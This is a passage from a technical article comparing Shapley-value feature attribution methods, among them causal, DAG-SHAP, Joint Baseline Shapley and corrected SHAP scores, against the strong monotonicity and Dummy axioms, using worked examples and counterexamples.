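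Selecting records can also break demand monotonicity, because raising a feature adds new records to the background. Suppose the model is f(x) = x, and x is 0, 9 or 10 with equal probability. If each person is compared with the people at or below their own value, someone at 9 gets an attribution of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and someone at 10 gets 10 − 6.33 = 3.67.

A third option keeps every record but lowers any background value above the explained value to the explained value, so that x′_i becomes min(x′_i, x_i). In the √x example, the baselines 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 2 and 2, and the attribution of x rises from 0.138 under the milder model to 0.333 under the steeper one. In the example with 0, 9 and 10, the attributions become 3 and 3.67, which is the right order. The order is right for any model that never decreases in feature i, because raising x_i adds to the contribution from each baseline below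 it and leaves the other contributions at zero or makes them positive.

The adjustment makes the baselines more artificial and makes the reference value differ from person to person. It also excludes comparisons with people who have more of a feature, so an applicant with the lowest income in the data gets an attribution of zero for income. A lender explaining a refusal should adjust in the other direction, raising any background value below the applicant's to match it. Each comparison is then with someone whose income is at least as high, so if the model relies more on income, the attribution for a low income can only become more negative.

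## Causal, density-weighted and corrected value functions

A fixed baseline guarantees strong monotonicity because it ignores which feature values occur together. Several newer value functions are designed to account for the data, or the causes behind it, without the faults of conditional expectations. They can be tested on the earlier models f₁ = y and f₂ = 0.1x, in the population where the two features agree 80% of the time. At the input (1, 1), conditional attributions give x 0.15 under f₁, which ignores x, and 0.035 under f₂, which depends only on x.

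### Setting a feature instead of learning it

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Learning that an employee has a degree changes one's estimate of her age, but giving her a degree would not change her age. A causal value function therefore replaces conditioning with intervention:

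v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to their values in the instance being explained and letting any features they affect change in response. The resulting attributions are called causal Shapley values. Do-Shapley values use the same formula with an outcome Y in place of f(X). Strong monotonicity compares models, so it applies to do-Shapley values only when Y is a model's output.

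Suppose that x causes y in the test population and nothing else links them. Setting x to 1 then raises the expected value of y from 0.5 to 0.8, just as learning that x = 1 does, but setting y has no effect on x. If y causes x, the roles are reversed.

| Causal direction | Model | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v(N) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x causes y | y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
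| x causes y | 0.1x | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| y causes x | y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y causes x | 0.1x | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

If x is the cause, it gets three times as much credit under the model that ignores it as under the other model, so strong monotonicity fails. If x is the effect, this pair of models satisfies the axiom, but the same problem arises for y, which would get 0.15 under the model f = x. The population is symmetric in x and y, so no amount of data from it can show which feature is the cause. Two analysts with the same model, data and input could therefore give x different attributions, 0.15 or 0, depending on the causal graph each assumes.

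Parafita and colleagues prove that a variable gets zero attribution if it is not a direct or indirect cause of the output. A feature that the model does not use can affect the output only through other features, so it gets zero attribution unless it causes a feature that the model uses. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a functional null, where the model does not use the feature, from a causal null, where no intervention on the feature changes the outcome. If x causes y and the model is f = y, then x is a functional null but not a causal null.

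### When causal attributions are strongly monotone

If feature i has no causal effect on the other features, setting it does not change their distribution, so the one-sided condition for independent features also applies here. If x_i is the highest or lowest value the feature can take, strong monotonicity holds for that feature and every pair of models, even if the feature is strongly correlated with the others.

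Contributions can still cancel for values between two others. If the features in the √x example are causally unrelated as well as independent, intervening gives the same coalition values as conditioning, so the attribution of x still falls from 0.032 to 0.

The earlier proof that Dummy requires independence also works for causal value functions, with P(z | do(x_i)) replacing P(z | x_i). If setting feature i changes the joint distribution of the other features, then feature i receives a nonzero attribution at some input for some model that ignores it. Leaving aside effects that cancel exactly, Dummy can therefore hold for every feature only if no feature causes another. In that case, causal attributions equal random-baseline attributions.

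For a linear model of two standardised normal features with no hidden common cause, the attribution of x₁ is

β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁/2 if x₁ causes x₂, and

β₁(x₁ − ρx₂/2) if x₂ causes x₁.

The two earlier examples then come out as follows.

| Attribution of x₁ | Conditional | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: coefficient of income from 1 to 2 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.7 → 1.2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |
| Hiring: coefficient of experience from 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.6 → −0.2 | −0.6 → −0.2 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

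The violation in the loan example disappears whichever feature is the cause, because the axiom compares magnitudes. The violation in the hiring example remains if long experience causes training to go out of date, which is the more plausible direction. When x₁ is the cause and β₂ is fixed, the sign condition becomes β₂ρ ≥ 0, which is the same for everyone whose x₁ is not average. When x₁ is the effect, its attribution is proportional to its own coefficient, so no pair of linear models violates the axiom.

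### Interventions on edges

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that causal Shapley values credit a feature with influence it inherited from its causes. Their method, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the arrows of the causal graph instead of among the features. In every ordering the method uses, an arrow comes after the arrows that lead into its starting point. Each feature receives the total credit of its outgoing arrows.

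If x causes y, the graph has three arrows, from x to y, from x to the output, and from y to the output. Under f = y, the arrow from x to y raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8 in every permitted order, and then the arrow from y to the output raises it to 1. So x gets 0.3 and y gets 0.2, although the model uses only y. Under f = 0.1x, x gets 0.05. DAG-SHAP thus doubles the credit given to the unused feature, which makes the violation larger.

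Sun and colleagues intend this. In their example, the second feature is the first plus non-negative noise, and the output is the larger of the two, so it equals the second feature on every possible record. At the input (1, 2), with a reference output of 0, interventions on whole features give the first feature 0.75 and the second 1.25, while DAG-SHAP gives them 1.5 and 0.5. Sun and colleagues prefer the DAG-SHAP result because the first feature also affects the output through the second.

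They define Dummy accordingly, requiring zero attribution only for a feature with no exogenous influence on the outcome, meaning influence that originates with the feature itself. A cause that the model does not use has such influence, so crediting it does not violate their version of Dummy. None of the eight properties they list for DAG-SHAP is a form of monotonicity.

### Weighting the output by the density

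Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the mixed inputs of baseline Shapley but multiply the model's output by the probability or density p of each mix:

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}) · p(x_S; x′_{N∖S}).

An impossible input then contributes nothing, whatever the model's output there. Yeh and colleagues call the Shapley value of this game Joint Baseline Shapley. They derive it from seven axioms for the value function:

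- Linearity: a weighted sum of models, or a mixture of distributions, has the corresponding weighted sum of worths.
- Symmetry: if f, p, the input and the baseline all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same worth.
- Dummy: if neither f nor p changes with a feature, adding it to a coalition does not change the worth.
- Null player: the worth of the empty coalition depends only on f and p at the baseline.
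- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p at inputs that agree with x on S.
- Robustness: if two models differ by at most ε after multiplication by p, their worths differ by at most a constant times ε.

Their theorem states that the product above is the only value function that satisfies all seven axioms. We can see why by starting with the empty coalition and letting p be any non-negative function. The null-player axiom, linearity and robustness make v(∅) a constant multiple of f(x′)p(x′). By set relevance, v({i}) depends only on inputs where feature i has the explained value x_i, so we can replace f and p with functions that agree with them on those inputs and ignore feature i. For these functions, Dummy gives v({i}) = v(∅), so v({i}) is the same multiple of f·p at the mixed input. Repeating this step extends the result to every coalition,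 and efficiency sets the multiple to 1. Uniqueness requires efficiency because a value function that is always zero satisfies the other six axioms, although Yeh and colleagues write that efficiency is not needed.

With baseline (0, 0), the test pair gives these values.

| Model | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v(N) | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
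| 0.1x | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Joint Baseline Shapley also violates strong monotonicity, since it gives x six times as much credit under the model that ignores x. When y = 1, changing x from 0 to 1 leaves the output of f₁ at 1 but makes the record four times as likely. The method is baseline Shapley applied to the product f·p, so it is strongly monotone in the slopes of that product, not those of f. Even when a model outputs 1 for everyone, x gets an attribution of −0.3 at the input (1, 0), because that record is rarer than the baseline.

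### Should Dummy take account of the density?

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails Sundararajan and Najmi's version of Dummy. They argue that a value function that uses the data needs a different version, in which a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. In the test population the density depends on x, so this version allows x to get credit.

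The reply is consistent, but the new axiom applies to very few features. If the density does not change with a feature, that feature is uniformly distributed and independent of all the others. A yes-or-no feature, for example, would have to be 1 for exactly half of the people with each combination of the other features. Conditional attributions also satisfy this version of Dummy, because they give an unused feature zero whenever it is independent of the rest. The new axiom is therefore no reason to prefer Joint Baseline Shapley to conditional attributions.

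At a given input and baseline, strong monotonicity holds for feature i if and only if switching that feature between its baseline and explained values leaves the probability of every mix unchanged. In that case, each marginal contribution is the baseline Shapley contribution multiplied by a probability, so the earlier proof applies. If the probability of some mix changes, feature i receives credit in a model that outputs 1 for that combination of the other features and 0 otherwise, even though the model doesn't use feature i.

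Even when features are independent, Joint Baseline Shapley can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use, as one of Yeh and colleagues' tests illustrates. The model is 10x₁ − 10x₂, the three features are independent standard normal variables, and the input is (3, −3, 10). They found that a learned estimate of the conditional expectation gave the unused x₃ more credit than the average of the other two, even with 100,000 records, because values near 10 are so rare. They report that Joint Baseline Shapley gave x₃ a low value with only ten records, and they count any value of zero or less as ideal. With the exact density and a baseline of zeros, however, x₃ gets about −2 times the attribution of x₁ or x₂, the largest magnitude of the three. Every combination of input and baseline values with x₃ = 10 has a density near zero, so adding x₃ to a coalition removes almost all of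 its value.

An experiment with 50 images also suggests that Joint Baseline Shapley explains the product f·p better than it explains the model f. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the most credit first and measured the area under the curve of the remaining output, where lower is better. For f·p, Joint Baseline Shapley scored 0.207 and baseline Shapley 0.27. For f alone, baseline Shapley did better, with 0.504 against 0.549.

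### Corrected SHAP scores

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) define value functions that do not average outputs. In their main game, v(S) = 1 if every input that agrees with the explained input on S has a similar prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. "Similar" means the same class for a classifier and within a chosen tolerance δ for a numerical model. The corrected SHAP scores are the Shapley values of this game.

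A coalition with worth 1 determines the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal such coalition, meaning one that no longer determines the prediction if any feature is removed. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In their earlier example, feature 1 alone determined the prediction but got a score of 0, while feature 2 got 0.25. The corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

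An unused feature is never relevant, so Dummy holds no matter how the features are correlated. With δ = 0, x gets an attribution of 0 under f = y and 1 under f = 0.1x, as strong monotonicity requires. In the √x example, x gets 1/2 under both models, so its attribution no longer drops.

In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) counts how often ordinary SHAP values conflict with relevance. The count covers all 65,536 functions that classify inputs with four yes-or-no features, and it treats every input as equally likely. Each percentage is the share of functions for which that conflict occurs at one or more inputs.

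| Conflict | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% |

Dummy holds in these cases because the features are independent, but a feature can be irrelevant at one input even though the model uses it. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a model that outputs 1 if at least one of four features is 1, explained at (0, 0, 0, 1). The fourth feature guarantees the output, so the other three are irrelevant. Their SHAP values are about −0.06 each, since learning that any of them is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. Whether these nonzero values are a mistake depends on whether the user wants to know what guaranteed the prediction or what changed its expected value.

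### A counterexample for the corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues neither prove nor refute strong monotonicity for their scores. The properties they propose concern relevance and whether the scores depend on the numbers used as outputs. Strong monotonicity fails for the models f₁ = x and f₂ = x + y, with two binary features, the input (1, 1) and any tolerance below 1. The slope in x is 1 in both models, so x should score at least as high under f₂ as under f₁. Under f₁, knowing x alone determines the prediction, so x scores 1. Under f₂, both features must be known to determine the prediction, so each scores 1/2. The score of x is also 1/2 under a steeper second model, such as 5x + y.

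The corrected scores add up to 1 for every model whose prediction is not already determined before any feature is known. If one feature alone determined the prediction and another feature begins to affect it, this total is divided between them. If a bank that considered only income started to count savings, the score for income would therefore fall, even if the bank also gave income more weight.

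The counterexample also applies to nuSHAP, a tool that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) introduced in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. nuSHAP estimates the Shapley values of the same game, but it can treat nearby values of a feature as equal so that the game is usable for continuous features. The two-valued example does not depend on this tolerance.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues distinguish explanations computed from the model itself from those computed from a sample of its behaviour. Marques-Silva notes that the sample can be the training data. Dummy can then fail again. Suppose that every applicant in the sample has either both a job and savings or neither, and that the model uses only savings. For an applicant with both, knowing about the job determines the prediction as fully as knowing about the savings, so the job gets half the credit although the model ignores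 it. Adding artificial records with a job and no savings would fix this, but it would require the model's output for applicants who do not exist, which is also the usual objection to baselines.

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a compromise in which v(S) is the share of matching inputs with a similar prediction. They compared the SHAP tool with a version based on this game, using six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 inputs, and the new version did so at none. They give no guarantee for this game, because for a yes-or-no classifier it is essentially the same as the original game.

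### What each replacement gives up

The value functions give x the following attributions in the test pair.

| Value function | Under y | Under 0.1x | Attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.035 | prediction minus average |
| Causal, x causes y | 0.15 | 0.05 | prediction minus average |
| Causal, y causes x | 0 | 0.035 | prediction minus average |
| DAG-SHAP, x causes y | 0.3 | 0.05 | prediction minus average |
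| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.15 | 0.025 | change in f·p from the baseline |
| Corrected scores, δ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0 | 0.1 | prediction minus baseline prediction |

Causal attributions still divide up the prediction, but someone has to supply the causal graph. Do-Shapley values also require the effect of setting each coalition's features to be computable from the data and the graph. Parafita and colleagues reduce the work by training one causal model to estimate all these effects. Credit for a cause the model doesn't use can be useful, for example to an applicant deciding whether to take a training course x that raises a test score y. Taking the course would improve the applicant's prediction even if the model used only y.

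Joint Baseline Shapley satisfies neither Dummy nor the usual form of efficiency. Under f = y, the prediction is 1 and the baseline prediction is 0, but the attributions add up to 0.4, the probability of the explained record. For a table with many columns, that probability can be tiny. But impossible inputs do not affect the attributions, and the density takes less computation to estimate than conditional expectations. In the image experiments, training the density estimator took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a model of the conditional expectation.

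The corrected scores satisfy Dummy but don't show the size or direction of a feature's effect. They are never negative, so an applicant refused because of a low income gets a positive score for income. If income is the only feature, raising its coefficient from 1 to 100 leaves its score at 1. The scores are also not linear. The feature x gets 1 under the model x and 0 under the model y, but 1/2 under x + y. An auditor therefore cannot explain a sum of decision trees by adding the scores for each tree.
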